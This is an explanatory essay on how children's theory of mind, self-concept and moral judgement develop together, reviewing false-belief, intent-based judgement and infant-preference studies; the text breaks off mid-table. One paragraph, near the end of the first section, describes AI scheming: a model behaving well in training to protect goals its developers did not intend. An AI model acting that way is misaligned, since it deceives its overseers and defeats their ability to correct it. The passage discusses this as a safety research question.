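# How theory of mind, self-concept and moral values develop together in children, and what this shows about AI training

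## What would it mean for theory of mind, self-concept and moral values to develop together?

Between about two and seven years old, children learn to work out what other people believe and intend, form an idea of who they are, find out what others expect of them, and come to hold moral values. Psychologists have mostly studied these changes separately, using different tests for each. The changes overlap in time, but whether they are one process is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on what "together" means.

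A story about a small accident shows how theory of mind, self-concept and moral values interact. A boy helping his teacher clear the tables throws away a paper bag that he thinks is rubbish, but another child's cupcake is inside. *The accidental transgressor* (Killen, Mulvey and colleagues, 2011) used this story to test whether children blame the boy.

To judge the boy fairly, a child has to see that he was wrong about what was in the bag and meant no harm. The cupcake's owner is mistaken too, since she will think it is still on the table until somebody tells her. She has lost something that belonged to her, whatever the boy intended. The boy may come away thinking of himself as a helper who made a mistake, or as a child who does bad things. He also has to know what other people expect of him. The teacher wants clean tables, the other children want him to leave their food alone, and somebody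 will probably want an apology. A three-year-old may understand some of this but not all of it.

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to people, including beliefs, desires and intentions that differ from one's own. In an everyday example from Wellman's *Theory of Mind* (2024), someone sees a woman searching her purse and concludes that she wants something, perhaps her phone, and that she thinks it is in the purse. A person's self-concept is their beliefs about who and what they are, for instance a fast runner or somebody's little brother. The moral self is the part of the self-concept that concerns being a good, honest or caring person.

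Moral values are harder to define. In *Moral Development*, Dahl and Srinivasan (2026) write that most definitions of morality cover concerns with other people's welfare, rights, justice and fairness, along with the reasoning, judgements, emotions and actions that reflect those concerns. These need not all develop at the same time. For example, a child can say that hitting is wrong and still hit. Any claim about when moral values appear therefore has to specify whether it is about what children say, feel or do.

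### Testing whether a child understands beliefs

The usual test of theory of mind is a false-belief task, which checks whether a child can predict what someone with a mistaken belief will do or say. The belief has to be mistaken because, if Maxi correctly believes his chocolate is in the cupboard, a child can predict where he will look just by knowing where the chocolate is. The child's answer shows whether they are using Maxi's belief or the chocolate's actual location only when the two differ.

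Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, describe the two main versions. In the change-of-location task, which Wimmer and Perner introduced in 1983, the child follows a short story:

1. Maxi puts his chocolate in the kitchen cupboard and goes out to play.
2. While he is away, his mother moves the chocolate to a drawer.
3. Maxi comes back, and the experimenter asks where he will look for it.
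4. The experimenter usually also asks where the chocolate really is and where Maxi put it, to make sure that the child has followed the story.

The right answer is the cupboard. Many three-year-olds choose the drawer.

In the unexpected-contents task, a child looks at a closed crayon box and says that it holds crayons, then opens it and finds sweets. The experimenter asks what Mary, who has never looked inside, will think is in the box. The experimenter can also ask about the child's own earlier belief, namely what the child thought was in the box before looking inside.

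Wellman and his co-authors pooled 178 studies that used such tasks. At 30 months, children gave the wrong answer more than 80% of the time, and at 44 months they were right about half the time. Each further year multiplied the odds of a right answer (right answers divided by wrong ones) by 2.94, so at 56 months children were right about 75% of the time. Nearly all the tasks offered two possible answers, so a child who guessed would be right half the time. Children younger than about 41 months did significantly worse than that. Their wrong answers consistently matched the real state of affairs, which suggests they were not simply confused.

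Wellman and colleagues concluded from the pooled results that children's understanding of belief itself changes in the preschool years. Some psychologists have objected that three-year-olds already understand false beliefs and fail the tasks for other reasons. The results partly support this objection, because some changes to the task raised scores. A group that would otherwise score 50% scored 66% if the experimenter explained that someone had moved the chocolate to trick Maxi. Letting the child move the chocolate had about the same effect, and having someone eat it raised the score to 68%. But these changes helped children of all ages by similar amounts, and the youngest children did no better than chance on any version. Some infants seem to register false beliefs in experiments that require no spoken answer, but the findings conflict, and Wellman reports that most researchers still think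 children acquire theory of mind in the preschool years.

The question about the child's own earlier belief is the most relevant to the self. Young children did no better on it than on the question about Mary. After seeing the sweets, they tended to say they had expected sweets all along. So children do not seem to understand their own beliefs first and then extend that understanding to other people. But this finding is only about access to one's own past thoughts, which is much narrower than a self-concept. For example, a child can know that she is a girl and a big sister and still misreport what she thought a minute ago.

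### The steps before and after false belief

False belief is one step in a longer sequence. In 2004 Wellman and Liu used a set of short tasks to find a consistent order of difficulty among preschoolers. Children first understand that two people can want different things (diverse desires), and next that two people can think different things about the same situation (diverse beliefs). They then understand that someone can be unaware of a fact and, at about four or five, that someone can be wrong about it (false belief). Later still, they understand that a person can feel one emotion and show another. The steps before false belief fall roughly between ages two and four, although one-year-olds already show some grasp of what people want and whether they acted on purpose.

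Children also take longer to link a belief to an emotion than to understand the belief. *False Belief Understanding and Moral Judgment in Young Children* (Ochoa, Rodini and Moses, 2022) cites an experiment by de Rosnay and colleagues in which a character wrongly thinks that a container holds a favourite food, when it actually holds something the character dislikes. Four- and five-year-olds could report the mistaken belief, but they predicted that the character would feel sad on seeing the closed container. Children didn't predict the emotion correctly until about six. A child can thus understand something for a year or more before applying it to a related problem, and the same may well be true of moral problems.

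Children do not develop theory of mind in quite the same order everywhere. In China, Japan and Singapore, they understand that someone can be ignorant of a fact before they understand that people can hold different beliefs. Wellman connects this with how parents talk to children, since parents in China talk more about knowing and parents in the United States more about thinking. If that explanation is right, conversation affects how theory of mind develops. It could easily affect moral development too, and the two would then tend to develop at the same time even if neither affected the other.

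### Moral rules and conventions

A child who never hits because the teacher forbids it has learned what the teacher expects, but it is less clear that the child holds a value. Social domain theory, which the psychologist Elliot Turiel and his collaborators developed from the 1970s, offers a way to tell the difference. It separates moral rules, which concern welfare, justice and rights, from conventions, which are arbitrary norms that keep social life in order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* contrasts one child hitting another, a moral violation, with a child wearing pajamas to school, a conventional one.

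The test is an interview. Smetana, Jambon and colleagues (2012), in *Reciprocal Associations Between Young Children's Developing Moral Judgments and Theory of Mind*, showed preschoolers drawings of a child hitting, shoving, teasing or calling someone names, and asked a fixed series of questions about each:

- Is it OK to do this?
- Would it be OK if the teacher did not see?
- Would it be OK if nobody had ever said that it was wrong?
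- Would it be OK if all the teachers agreed to allow it?
- Would it be OK at home or at another school?
- Should the child get in trouble, and if so, a little or a lot?

A child who treats the rule against hitting as moral answers no to all of the middle four questions. If the rule is a convention, such as the one about pajamas, the child thinks breaking it is fine when the teachers allow it. Children begin to separate the two kinds of rule at about three and do so more reliably by four. Dahl and Srinivasan note that three- and four-year-olds typically call hitting wrong even when no rule forbids it or adults have allowed it. Piaget and Kohlberg, influential early theorists of moral development, had believed that young children confuse morality with convention.

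Conventions still matter to children. Schmidt and Rakoczy (2023) review research on how children learn norms and conclude that children pick norms up quickly and enforce them on others, even as unaffected bystanders. But moral and conventional norms seem to develop differently. *The codevelopment of moral and conventional normative stances* reports that children's protests against moral breaches were stable between the ages of two and a half and three and a half, while their protests against conventional breaches were not.

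Richard Shweder and Jonathan Haidt argued that Turiel's definition fits non-Western cultures badly, because people there treat a much wider range of acts as moral issues. The objection has less force in the simplest cases, since most children everywhere think unprovoked violence is wrong. They differ over whether someone may use force to defend their honour or on the orders of an authority. Findings about hitting are therefore safer to generalise than findings about loyalty, purity or obedience.

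Another limit, more important here, is that the drawings of hitting and shoving don't show what the wrongdoer believed or wanted, so a child can answer every question in the interview without thinking about anyone's beliefs. Children do have to think about beliefs to answer questions about the cupcake story, so two children could give identical answers about hitting and disagree completely about the boy with the bag.

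### From birth to seven

Dahl and Srinivasan divide moral development into precursors, the emergence of morality, and later changes. The precursors begin within hours of birth, when newborns cry more if they hear another newborn cry. By their first birthday, infants help and hit other people increasingly often, and their families respond with strong encouragement or disapproval. By their second birthday, most children sometimes try to comfort a person in distress. In some experiments, infants have preferred helpful puppets over ones that hindered others, but researchers now dispute whether that result replicates.

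Children show clear signs of morality by their third birthday. They protest when one puppet destroys another's property, try to share things fairly, and explain that hitting is wrong because it hurts. They also show guilt over their own misbehaviour, so they already apply some standard to themselves as well as to others. Yet most of these children would fail a false-belief task. Children typically begin to pass at four or five, and at about six they can work out what a person with a mistaken belief will feel. They take even longer to learn to judge accidents. In the work that Ochoa and colleagues review, children did not credit the boy who accidentally threw away the cupcake with good intentions at high rates until they were seven or eight.

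Children condemn hitting, and give a moral reason for it, about a year before they understand false beliefs, so condemning hitting cannot require that understanding. It could still require something more basic, such as knowing that other people have wishes and can feel pain. The later, more demanding judgement about an accident could also require an understanding of false belief. To test whether morality depends on theory of mind, researchers therefore need to specify which moral judgement and which step in understanding minds they mean.

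### Three meanings of "together"

The weakest meaning is synchrony, where two abilities appear at about the same age, whether or not either affects the other. For example, children cut their back teeth and begin to join words into sentences at roughly the same time, though nobody thinks one helps the other. A researcher can establish synchrony just by testing children of different ages on both abilities and comparing how their scores change with age. Flavell and colleagues did something like this in 1992 with three-, four- and five-year-olds. They found that children's understanding of other people's factual beliefs, moral beliefs, conventions, values and ownership mostly advanced in step. They took this as a sign of one underlying change in how children conceive of the mind. That may be right, but general growth in language or memory could also produce the same pattern.

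Dependence is a stronger claim, that one ability cannot develop, or develops late, without the other. The two need not develop at the same time, because a prerequisite can be in place for years before anything builds on it, as counting is before long division. Kohlberg claimed dependence when he called Piaget's stages of logical thought "necessary but not sufficient" for his own stages of moral judgement. Such claims can be tested in children who acquire the supposed prerequisite late or not at all. Deaf children of hearing parents, for example, often reach theory-of-mind milestones years after their hearing peers, because they miss so much talk about what people think. If a moral judgement depends on one of those milestones, it should be late in these children too. Finding children who clearly make the judgement without having reached the milestone would be strong evidence against dependence.

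With entanglement, the growth of each ability changes the course of the other's growth. Neither has to be strictly necessary. A child who often asks why somebody hurt her may get better at reading intentions, and better reading of intentions may then soften her view of accidents. Testing this takes repeated measurements of the same children. Write *T* for a child's score on theory of mind and *M* for the score on moral judgement, with 1 and 2 for an earlier and a later visit:

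*M*₂ = *a*·*M*₁ + *b*·*T*₁ + error

*T*₂ = *c*·*T*₁ + *d*·*M*₁ + error

Children who score high on something tend to keep scoring high on it, and the terms *a* and *c* account for this. If only *b* differs from zero, theory of mind predicts later changes in moral judgement, but moral judgement doesn't predict later changes in theory of mind. If the two abilities are entangled, both *b* and *d* should differ from zero. Smetana and colleagues used this kind of design, interviewing 70 children three times over a year. It gives much stronger evidence than measuring children once, but weaker evidence than an experiment. Parents who respond to a fight by asking how the victim feels might improve both abilities at different speeds, and the equations could then show each ability influencing the other when neither did.

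The difference between these meanings also matters for AI. Some safety researchers worry about scheming, in which a model behaves well in training to protect or advance goals that its developers did not intend. A model can scheme only if it has situational awareness, meaning that it knows it is a model, knows how its developers train or test it, and uses that knowledge. The ordering argument, as it can be called, is that the risk depends on whether the model learns the intended goal or acquires situational awareness first. Childhood may be an example of learning in which neither comes first, because children are still acquiring values while they find out who they are and what others expect of them. For this to be more than a loose analogy, values and self-knowledge must alter each other as they develop, not just develop at the same time, and training a model must resemble raising a child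 in the respects that matter.

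## When do children start to judge an act by its intention?

Theory of mind and moral values are most directly linked when a child judges someone who meant well but did harm, or who meant harm but did none. The child can judge by what the person meant to do, which is an intention-based judgement, or by what the act caused, which is an outcome-based judgement. If moral values depend on theory of mind at all, they should do so in these cases.

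### Piaget's broken cups

In a 1932 book, the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget described telling children pairs of stories and asking which character was naughtier. In the best-known pair, one boy opens a door and breaks fifteen cups he couldn't have known were behind it. Another boy breaks one cup while reaching into a cupboard for jam he shouldn't be taking. *Explaining the U-Shaped Development of Intent-Based Moral Judgments* (Margoni and Surian, 2016) reports that six- and seven-year-olds thought the boy who broke fifteen cups was naughtier, while older children chose the boy who was reaching for the jam. *Preschoolers Focus on Others' Intentions When Forming Sociomoral Judgments* (Van de Vondervoort and Hamlin, 2018) places the change between the ages of eight and ten.

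Piaget thought the change reflected a new idea of what morality is. *The development of intent-based moral judgment* (Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues, 2013) summarises his reasoning. A young child takes right and wrong from adults, and the clearest sign that an act was wrong is that somebody gets punished for it. Bad results usually bring punishment, so the child judges by results. Later the child cooperates with other children as equals and comes to see rules as agreements between them. Keeping an agreement means considering the other person's point of view, so the child starts to notice what people were trying to do.

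The stories were a poor test of this theory. Neither boy means to break anything, so they differ in how obedient they were beforehand, not in what they intended to do to the cups. The amount of damage also changes with the motive, so a child who cares about motives, but cares slightly more about fifteen broken cups, gives the same answer as a child who ignores motives. When later researchers stated the intention outright, kept the damage equal, or asked about the person rather than the act, even three-year-olds took intentions into account.

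Even with these improvements, younger children have repeatedly given more weight to the outcome than older children do when intention and outcome conflict. Young children can consider intentions, but it is still unclear why they so often don't base their judgments on them.

### Naughty first, punishable later

Cushman and colleagues thought the answer depended partly on which judgment the experimenter asks for. Adults judge whether an act was wrong mostly by the person's state of mind, but the outcome also affects how much punishment they think the person deserves. Suppose two nannies each thoughtlessly leave a baby in a locked car on a hot day. One car's vents happen to stay open and the baby is fine, while the other car's vents close and the baby dies. People tend to call the two acts equally wrong but say the second nanny deserves far more punishment.

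To see when this pattern begins, the researchers tested 293 children aged four to eight at the Museum of Science in Boston. Each child heard two short illustrated stories. In one version of the accident story, a boy throws a ball towards the bin where it belongs and breaks his mother's mirror. In the matching story of a failed attempt, another boy throws the ball at the mirror on purpose, but it lands in the bin. The experimenter checked that the child knew what the boy wanted and what happened, then asked, in random order, whether he was "a bad, naughty boy" and whether he should be punished.

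Across all ages, the first answer that each child gave to the first story came out as follows:

| | Said the character was naughty | Said the character should be punished |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental harm | 34% | 53% |
| Failed attempt to harm | 77% | 56% |

Like adults, the children relied more on intention when judging naughtiness and more on outcome when judging punishment, except for the four-year-olds, who treated the two questions alike. The researchers measured the gap between the verdicts by adding the two differences, which for the whole table would be 19 plus 21 percentage points. The gap was 26 points at age five and grew each year to 46 points at eight.

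Cushman and colleagues concluded that children first form an idea of wrongness based on intention, and that this idea then limits what they are willing to punish. They supported this with a mediation analysis, which tests whether one change statistically accounts for another. Older children were less willing to punish accidents. Let *c* be the size of that age effect, and *c*′ what remains of it once the analysis takes account of whether each child called the character naughty. The share that naughtiness accounts for is then roughly

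(*c* − *c*′) / *c*

Naughtiness accounted for 98% of the effect of age on punishment. When the researchers reversed the analysis, punishment accounted for only 27% of the effect of age on naughtiness. The difference was smaller but still clear when they used only the first story (75% and 28%).

Each child was tested only once, so these figures can't show that any individual child changed one judgement before the other. The effect of question order is better evidence, because the researchers assigned the order at random. Of the children who began with the punishment question, 52% said that the accidental wrongdoer should be punished, compared with 30% of those who had just decided whether he was naughty. The order made almost no difference to whether children called him naughty (27% and 24%). Thinking about naughtiness seems to have reminded children of a reason not to punish. It had no such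 effect on four-year-olds, presumably because most of them did not yet have that reason.

A child needs the same understanding of the boy's mind to answer both questions. If only theory of mind had to develop, children should begin to use intentions in both verdicts at the same time. They begin at different times, so something about their moral concepts seems to change as well.

The four-year-olds did take intention into account, though. In a small preliminary study, children of that age condemned deliberate harm about 90% of the time, compared with 59% for accidents in the main study. The researchers had to discard 28% of the four-year-olds' responses because the children got a basic fact about the story wrong. In the preliminary study, the usual mistake was to deny that the boy had wanted to break the mirror, which suggests that some young children find it hard to accept that anybody would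 want to do that.

### When the harm comes from a mistaken belief

In the stories that Cushman and colleagues used, accidents happen because a ball goes astray or a paint can slips. The boy who throws away the cupcake, however, does what he sets out to do, and the harm comes from his mistaken belief about what is in the bag.

Killen and colleagues gave the cupcake story and a standard false-belief task to 162 children aged about 3.5, 5.5 and 7.5. Children who failed the false-belief task were more likely to say that the boy had bad intentions. In a second experiment, with 46 children, those who failed the task also found it more acceptable to punish him.

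The children who failed were also more likely to give moral reasons when they blamed him, so they evidently did care about right and wrong. They seem to have misread his act and then applied an ordinary rule about other people's belongings to it.

Dependence is one explanation for this, but there are others. Older children do better on false-belief tasks and on almost everything else. *Priming Children's Use of Intentions in Moral Judgement with Metacognitive Training* (2016) points out that passing a false-belief task also takes general skills such as self-control, which could help with moral judgements directly. The story also never states what the boy wanted, so a child has to assume that he would have kept the cupcake if he had known about it. And a child might reasonably think that he should have looked in the bag. *Intention Attribution and the Development of Moral Evaluation* (Hilton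 and Kuhlmeier, 2019) reviews research in which three-year-olds judged careless people as if they had done harm on purpose.

Ochoa and colleagues note that most of the five-year-olds in Killen's study correctly said what the boy believed was in the bag, but they still rated his intentions as neutral rather than good.

### A U-shaped course?

Margoni and Surian think that children can already judge an act by its intention before the preschool years, but that this ability is hard to see during those years. Their argument starts from experiments with babies. In one, by the psychologist Kiley Hamlin, eight-month-olds watched a puppet struggle to open a box while other puppets tried to help or hinder it, not always successfully. The babies reached for a puppet that had tried and failed to help rather than one that had succeeded in hindering. They showed no preference between successful and failed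 helpers.

Together with the preschool studies, this gives a U-shaped curve. Intentions matter most in infancy, outcomes matter more at about three to five, and then intentions matter most again. Margoni and Surian find it implausible that children would acquire a way of evaluating people, replace it with a worse one and then change back. They argue that moral understanding stays much the same, and that preschoolers judge by outcomes because their executive function is limited. Executive function is the general ability to hold information in mind, suppress an obvious response and switch to another. A broken mirror is hard to ignore, so a child who is asked about it has to suppress the obvious answer. Babies don't have this difficulty because the infant studies don't ask them questions.

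This account is right only if preschoolers judge by intention when the task makes fewer demands on them, and if the findings about babies are sound. The evidence for the first condition is fairly good.

Van de Vondervoort and Hamlin showed three- and four-year-olds a live puppet show adapted from the one for infants. A duck tries to open a box with a toy inside. One rabbit tries to help lift the lid, and another jumps on it to slam it shut. Either rabbit can succeed or fail. The children then said which rabbit they liked, which was nicer and which should get in trouble. In two experiments with 195 children, both age groups said that the rabbit with the better intention was nicer and that the other should get in trouble, even when the helper had failed and the duck had got its toy despite the hinderer. The three-year-olds were less consistent when the harmful intention was ambiguous.

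In another experiment with 100 children, both rabbits had the same intention and only the outcomes differed. Four-year-olds comparing two well-meaning rabbits reliably judged them by the outcome, but otherwise the children showed no consistent preference. Children seem to have used outcomes mainly to choose between rabbits whose intentions were equally good or bad.

This is good evidence that preschoolers don't generally put outcomes first. But it has less bearing on accidents, because none of the rabbits did harm by accident. When the helper failed, the box just stayed shut. The hinderer also slammed the lid, so a child could object to the slamming without considering its intention.

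Cushman and colleagues proposed that young children have this kind of reaction to "bad acts", which would explain a puzzle in their results. Among children judging the first story they heard, about 70% at every age condemned the failed attempt, while condemnation of the accident fell steeply with age. On this account, a child can condemn an attempt to break a mirror by reacting to the bad act. An accident contains no bad act, but to excuse it the child must also understand that the absence of a bad intention matters.

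### Helping children through the reasoning

In *The ontogeny of intent-based normative judgments*, Proft and Rakoczy (2019) directly compared slips with mistaken beliefs. They tested 70 five-year-olds, 70 seven-year-olds and 48 adults in Germany. In one story, Grandma's flowers need yellow fertiliser, and blue fertiliser kills them. Lisa uses the blue on purpose. Kathrin trips and knocks a box of blue fertiliser onto the flowers. Maja pours from a yellow box without knowing somebody has put blue fertiliser in it. Each participant compared Lisa with either Kathrin or Maja, judging how wrong each act was, how mean each character was and how much punishment each deserved.

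Adults excused Kathrin and Maja equally. Children of both ages made more allowance for the slip than for the mistaken belief, and the five-year-olds did not reliably distinguish Maja from Lisa at all. Proft and Rakoczy think this is because a mistaken belief takes two steps of reasoning:

1. Maja thought the box held yellow fertiliser, so she did not mean to kill the flowers.
2. She did not mean to kill the flowers, so she deserves less blame.

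With Kathrin, a child can go straight to the second step, since it is obvious that she tripped.

To test the steps separately, the researchers asked 32 five-year-olds only whether each character had done it intentionally. The children said yes about two-thirds of the time for the deliberate wrongdoer and one-third of the time for the mistaken one, only slightly better than guessing. In another experiment, with 74 five-year-olds, some had to answer that question before giving a moral verdict. These children made as much allowance for the mistaken belief as other children made for the slip.

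Proft and Rakoczy conclude that five-year-olds have the necessary understanding and struggle only to put the two steps together, which goes a little further than the evidence. When a child gave the wrong answer about whether Maja had acted intentionally, the experimenter corrected it and explained that Maja didn't know about the blue fertiliser. So the experiment shows that five-year-olds accept "she didn't mean to" as an excuse once they know it is true, but not that they can reliably work out for themselves whether it is true.

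The same stories also included broken conventions, such as putting green fish in a tank meant only for red ones. Participants of all ages made less allowance for good intentions when a convention was broken than when somebody was harmed, although five-year-olds showed this difference only for slips. Proft and Rakoczy compare broken conventions to chess, where moving the king two squares is wrong whether or not the player knows the rules, and a person can point that out without blaming anybody.

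Ochoa and colleagues made the task easier in another way. In their first study, 64 four- and five-year-olds heard stories like one about Bobby, who has a kitten in one container and a skunk in another. Bobby says he wants to make his friend happy, or upset, and then leaves. In the false-belief version, the animals swap places while he is gone, so he gives his friend the wrong one. Five-year-olds who understood his mistake said he was being nice if he had meant to give the kitten. Four-year-olds who understood it were no better at judging him by his intention than children who did not.

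The second study tested 109 children and 42 adults. The researchers used a single box, dropped several questions and cut the session from 45 minutes to ten or less. This time, the four-year-olds who understood the mistake also answered correctly. But the researchers had also changed the question. It now asked whether the character was "trying to be nice, mean, or just okay", which is closer to asking what the character wanted than to asking for a moral judgment.

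The simpler task did not improve either age group's judgments about punishment. Children were no more likely to punish a character who meant to upset a friend than one who meant to please, whether or not they understood the mistaken belief. Adults had little difficulty. If weak memory and self-control were the only obstacle, the simpler task should have helped with punishment as well. Executive function probably explains some of the delay in judging intentions, but children also seem to need to understand how intention bears on punishment, as Cushman and colleagues had argued.

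### Do babies prefer helpers?

The evidence from babies is weaker. It goes back to a 2007 experiment in which Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a character trying to climb a hill. A helper pushed it up and a hinderer pushed it down, and the infants tended to reach for the helper when offered both. In a later study by Hamlin and Wynn, in which a puppet tried to open a box, 75% of nine-month-olds chose the helper. Some psychologists took results like these as evidence that humans are born with a moral sense.

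Other laboratories had trouble getting the same result. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, repeated the box study twice with different experimenters and did not reproduce its result. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, repeated the hill study using animated videos, with detailed advice from Hamlin. Of their 32 infants, 16 reached for the helper.

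Because small studies can miss a real effect, 37 laboratories ran the hill experiment together using one agreed procedure. In *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, Lucca and colleagues (2025) report results for 567 infants aged about five to ten months. About 49% chose the helper, where chance would give 50%. In a comparison condition, an inanimate object replaced the climber, and about 56% chose the character that pushed it up, which also did not differ reliably from chance. The researchers concluded that the preference for helpers is weaker than earlier studies suggested, develops later, or does not exist.

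The hill experiment therefore no longer supports the claim that babies have a moral sense. But *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (July 2026) found that 11-month-olds looked more at helpers in a scenario with a ball. Looking may be a more sensitive measure than a single reach, though a baby can look at something without approving of it. The methods used to study babies may also be part of the problem. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (2026), which reviews ten years of large collaborations, concludes that current methods have limitations that larger samples cannot fix.

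Lucca and colleagues did not test whether babies care more about intentions than outcomes, so their study does not overturn Hamlin's finding with eight-month-olds. But that finding relies on the same measure, reaching for a puppet, and assumes that babies distinguish helpers from hinderers. Even if the finding is right, it is poor evidence for anything inborn. Five-month-olds in the same experiment showed no preference whenever one of the puppets had failed, so babies would have had at least five months of watching people before they began to consider intentions.

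Without reliable evidence from infancy, the findings fit a gradual rise in children's use of intentions rather than a U-shaped curve. This rise shows up earlier in some tasks than in others, and it begins well before children can explain their judgements. At 21 months, toddlers who have failed to get a toy from two adults are more likely to help the one who tried to give it to them than the one who refused. Three-year-olds are less willing to help an adult who has tried to harm somebody, even if the attempt failed.

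### What depends on understanding beliefs

Children can condemn plain harm without understanding false belief. In Ochoa's first study, even the children who failed the false-belief questions judged Bobby harshly when he knew he was giving the skunk and did so on purpose. In a standard story about one child pushing another off a swing, 61 of the 64 children called the pusher mean. Only 62% of the four-year-olds among them passed the standard false-belief task, not reliably better than guessing.

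In the stories where Bobby was mistaken, however, every child heard him say what he wanted, but in both studies only those who understood his mistake could use that information. The reasons children gave for their punishments suggest why. Those who had failed the belief questions mentioned the character's thoughts or wishes in 39% of their explanations, just as often as other children did, but they were right only 42% of the time, compared with 85% for the children who had passed. They appear to have assumed that a character who handed over a spider knew it was in the box and so must have wanted to upset the friend, and to have punished the character for that. This is better evidence that moral judgment depends on understanding beliefs than a correlation between two test scores, because it shows how misunderstanding a belief leads to the wrong verdict.

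It is less clear how much theory of mind a child needs. To excuse Maja, it may be enough to realise that she didn't know what was in the box, and most children understand ignorance before they understand false belief. Toddlers may manage with even less. *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs* (Woo, 2022) reports that toddlers favour people who mean to help, even when a false belief stops them from helping. If that holds up, the judgements children can put into words depend on theory of mind, but not every response to another person's intentions does.

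Theory of mind and moral judgement may also influence each other, since Smetana and colleagues found that early moral judgements predicted later theory of mind too. Children in some societies may not come to excuse such mistakes, because adults there give intentions much less weight. Even in these studies, the five-year-olds who knew what Bobby believed and wanted still could not decide whether he deserved a treat or a timeout.

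## Does understanding minds change moral judgement, or the other way round?

A child who thinks Bobby knew he was handing over a skunk will blame him for it. In this sense, moral judgement uses theory of mind, much as it uses memory of who did what. Whether theory of mind affects the development of moral judgement, or the reverse, is a separate question. A child might get better at understanding what other people think without getting better at judging right and wrong, and thinking about right and wrong might teach a child something about minds.

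Many researchers have assumed that understanding minds comes before moral judgement, as Kohlberg assumed logical thought does. The psychologist Cecilia Wainryb has defended a more specific version of this view. In an experiment that Smetana and colleagues describe, Wainryb and Ford told children about people who treated girls and boys unequally. These people held either a moral belief that the child did not share, such as that it is fine to be nicer to girls, or a factual one, such as that girls need more food and so should get a bigger snack. Five- and seven-year-olds were more lenient when the unfairness came from a factual belief. Three-year-olds condemned everybody, because they could not grasp that the person believed something different, even when the experimenter told them so. Wainryb concluded that before about five, children's limited understanding of minds constrains how they see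 moral situations.

Joshua Knobe, a philosopher who runs experiments on everyday judgements, has argued for an influence in the opposite direction. On his view, whether people think an act was bad affects whether they think it was intentional.

Smetana and her co-authors proposed that the influence goes both ways. Small children are often hit or teased, which gives them good reason to wonder why somebody did it. Adults' remarks, such as "you made him cry", direct attention to what the other child felt. One earlier study found that children understood false beliefs better if their parents disciplined them by asking them to think about the victim's feelings. But parents who talk like this may differ from other parents in many ways, and the researchers tested the children only once.

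### Did Andy upset her on purpose?

In Knobe's best-known story, the vice president of a company tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman says he doesn't care about harming the environment and just wants to make money. The programme goes ahead, and the environment suffers. Adults tend to say that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. In another version, the programme helps the environment and the chairman is just as indifferent, but adults tend to say that he did not help it intentionally. Psychologists call this difference the side-effect effect. It is puzzling because the chairman wants the same thing in both versions and knows equally well what will happen.

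In *Acting Intentionally and the Side-Effect Effect*, Leslie, Knobe and Cohen (2006) tested whether preschoolers show this effect too. They first checked that young children understand indifference by asking 41 children aged three to six how a character would feel about getting, or not getting, a food that the character loved, hated or didn't care about. Even the three-year-olds predicted that the indifferent character would feel neutral either way.

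In the main experiment, 122 children each heard one version of a story about a boy named Andy, who wants to take his frog to Janine's house. In the bad version, Janine hates frogs and will get upset. In the good version, she loves frogs and will be happy. In both versions, the experimenter told the child that Andy does not care how Janine will feel, and checked that the child understood this. Andy then takes the frog over, and Janine reacts as expected. The experimenter asked whether Andy made her upset (or happy) on purpose.

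Three-year-olds mostly said yes to everything (81%). Four- and five-year-olds said yes more often when Janine was upset than when she was happy, as adults do. But this difference appeared only among children who had correctly said that Andy didn't care. Those children made up 27% of three-year-olds, 65% of four-year-olds and 79% of five-year-olds. So a bad result seems to affect what children think about Andy's mind, but perhaps only after they understand something fairly subtle about his mind. Only 27 of the four- and five-year-olds failed the question about caring, so the experiment could easily have missed a smaller effect among them.

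The two versions also differed in wording, presumably by accident. In the good version, Andy takes the frog over "just for himself". In the bad version, he takes it over "anyway", which could suggest that he considered Janine's feelings and decided to ignore them. Rakoczy, Behne and colleagues (2015) removed this difference in *The Side-Effect Effect in Children Is Robust*. They told stories to 54 German children aged four and five. In one story, a mouse and a bunny share a cage, and a character opens it to play with the mouse, knowing that the bunny will get out too. Some children heard that the bunny's escape made its owner happy or frightened. Others heard that it followed or broke an arbitrary rule about whether bunnies belong in cages.

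The children still said more often that the character had let the bunny out intentionally when the result was bad. This happened just as much with the arbitrary rule as with the frightened owner, although the experiment, with about 23 children in each group, was too small to rule out a modest difference. The effect therefore seems to concern norms in general, not just morality. Rakoczy and his co-authors think it may even be sensible, because breaking a rule reveals more about what somebody wants or is willing to do than following one, which they could be doing only because the rule requires it.

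The effect also depends on the story and on the wording of the question. *The Side-Effect Effect in Theory of Mind and Moral Judgement* (Lee, 2009, in Korean) reports five experiments in South Korea. Neither children nor university students showed the effect with stories about making someone upset or happy, but five-year-olds and adults both showed it with stories about the environment. *Can Unintended Side Effects be Intentional?* reports that adults rarely call a bad side effect intentional if they can choose from several descriptions, including that the person caused it "knowingly". The preschoolers could answer only yes or no, so some of those who said that Andy upset Janine on purpose may have meant that he knew she would be upset.

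Even if Knobe is right about the effect, it concerns how a child answers one question at one moment. It shows that judgements about minds are not independent of judgements about norms, but not that a child who cares more about right and wrong will understand minds better a year later.

### Seventy children over a year

To look for that kind of influence, Smetana and her co-authors visited 70 children three times, six months apart. The children were between 2.4 and 4.3 years old at the start and came from four daycare centres in a middle-class American suburb. Five had dropped out by the third visit. At each visit, the children did the interview about hitting, shoving, teasing and name-calling, which covers six moral criteria, and five theory-of-mind tasks: one on people wanting different things, one on people believing different things, two on false beliefs and one on how somebody with a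 mistaken belief will feel. On average the children passed 2.6 tasks on the first visit and 3.5 on the third.

The researchers analysed the scores with a cross-lagged model. This is the earlier pair of equations for *T* and *M*, with the child's age added. The cross-lagged paths are *b*, the weight of earlier theory of mind in predicting later moral judgement, and *d*, the weight of earlier moral judgement in predicting later theory of mind. To see what *d* measures, imagine two children of the same age who have the same theory-of-mind score on the second visit, though one gives more moral answers. If *d* is positive, that child will tend to have the better theory-of-mind score six months later. The researchers fitted a separate model for each moral criterion. Eight of the paths were significant:

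| Moral judgement | Did it predict later theory of mind? | Did theory of mind predict it later? |
|---|---|---|
| The act is not OK | Yes, positively, in the second six months | No |
| It is wrong even if the teacher doesn't see | Yes, positively, in both periods | No |
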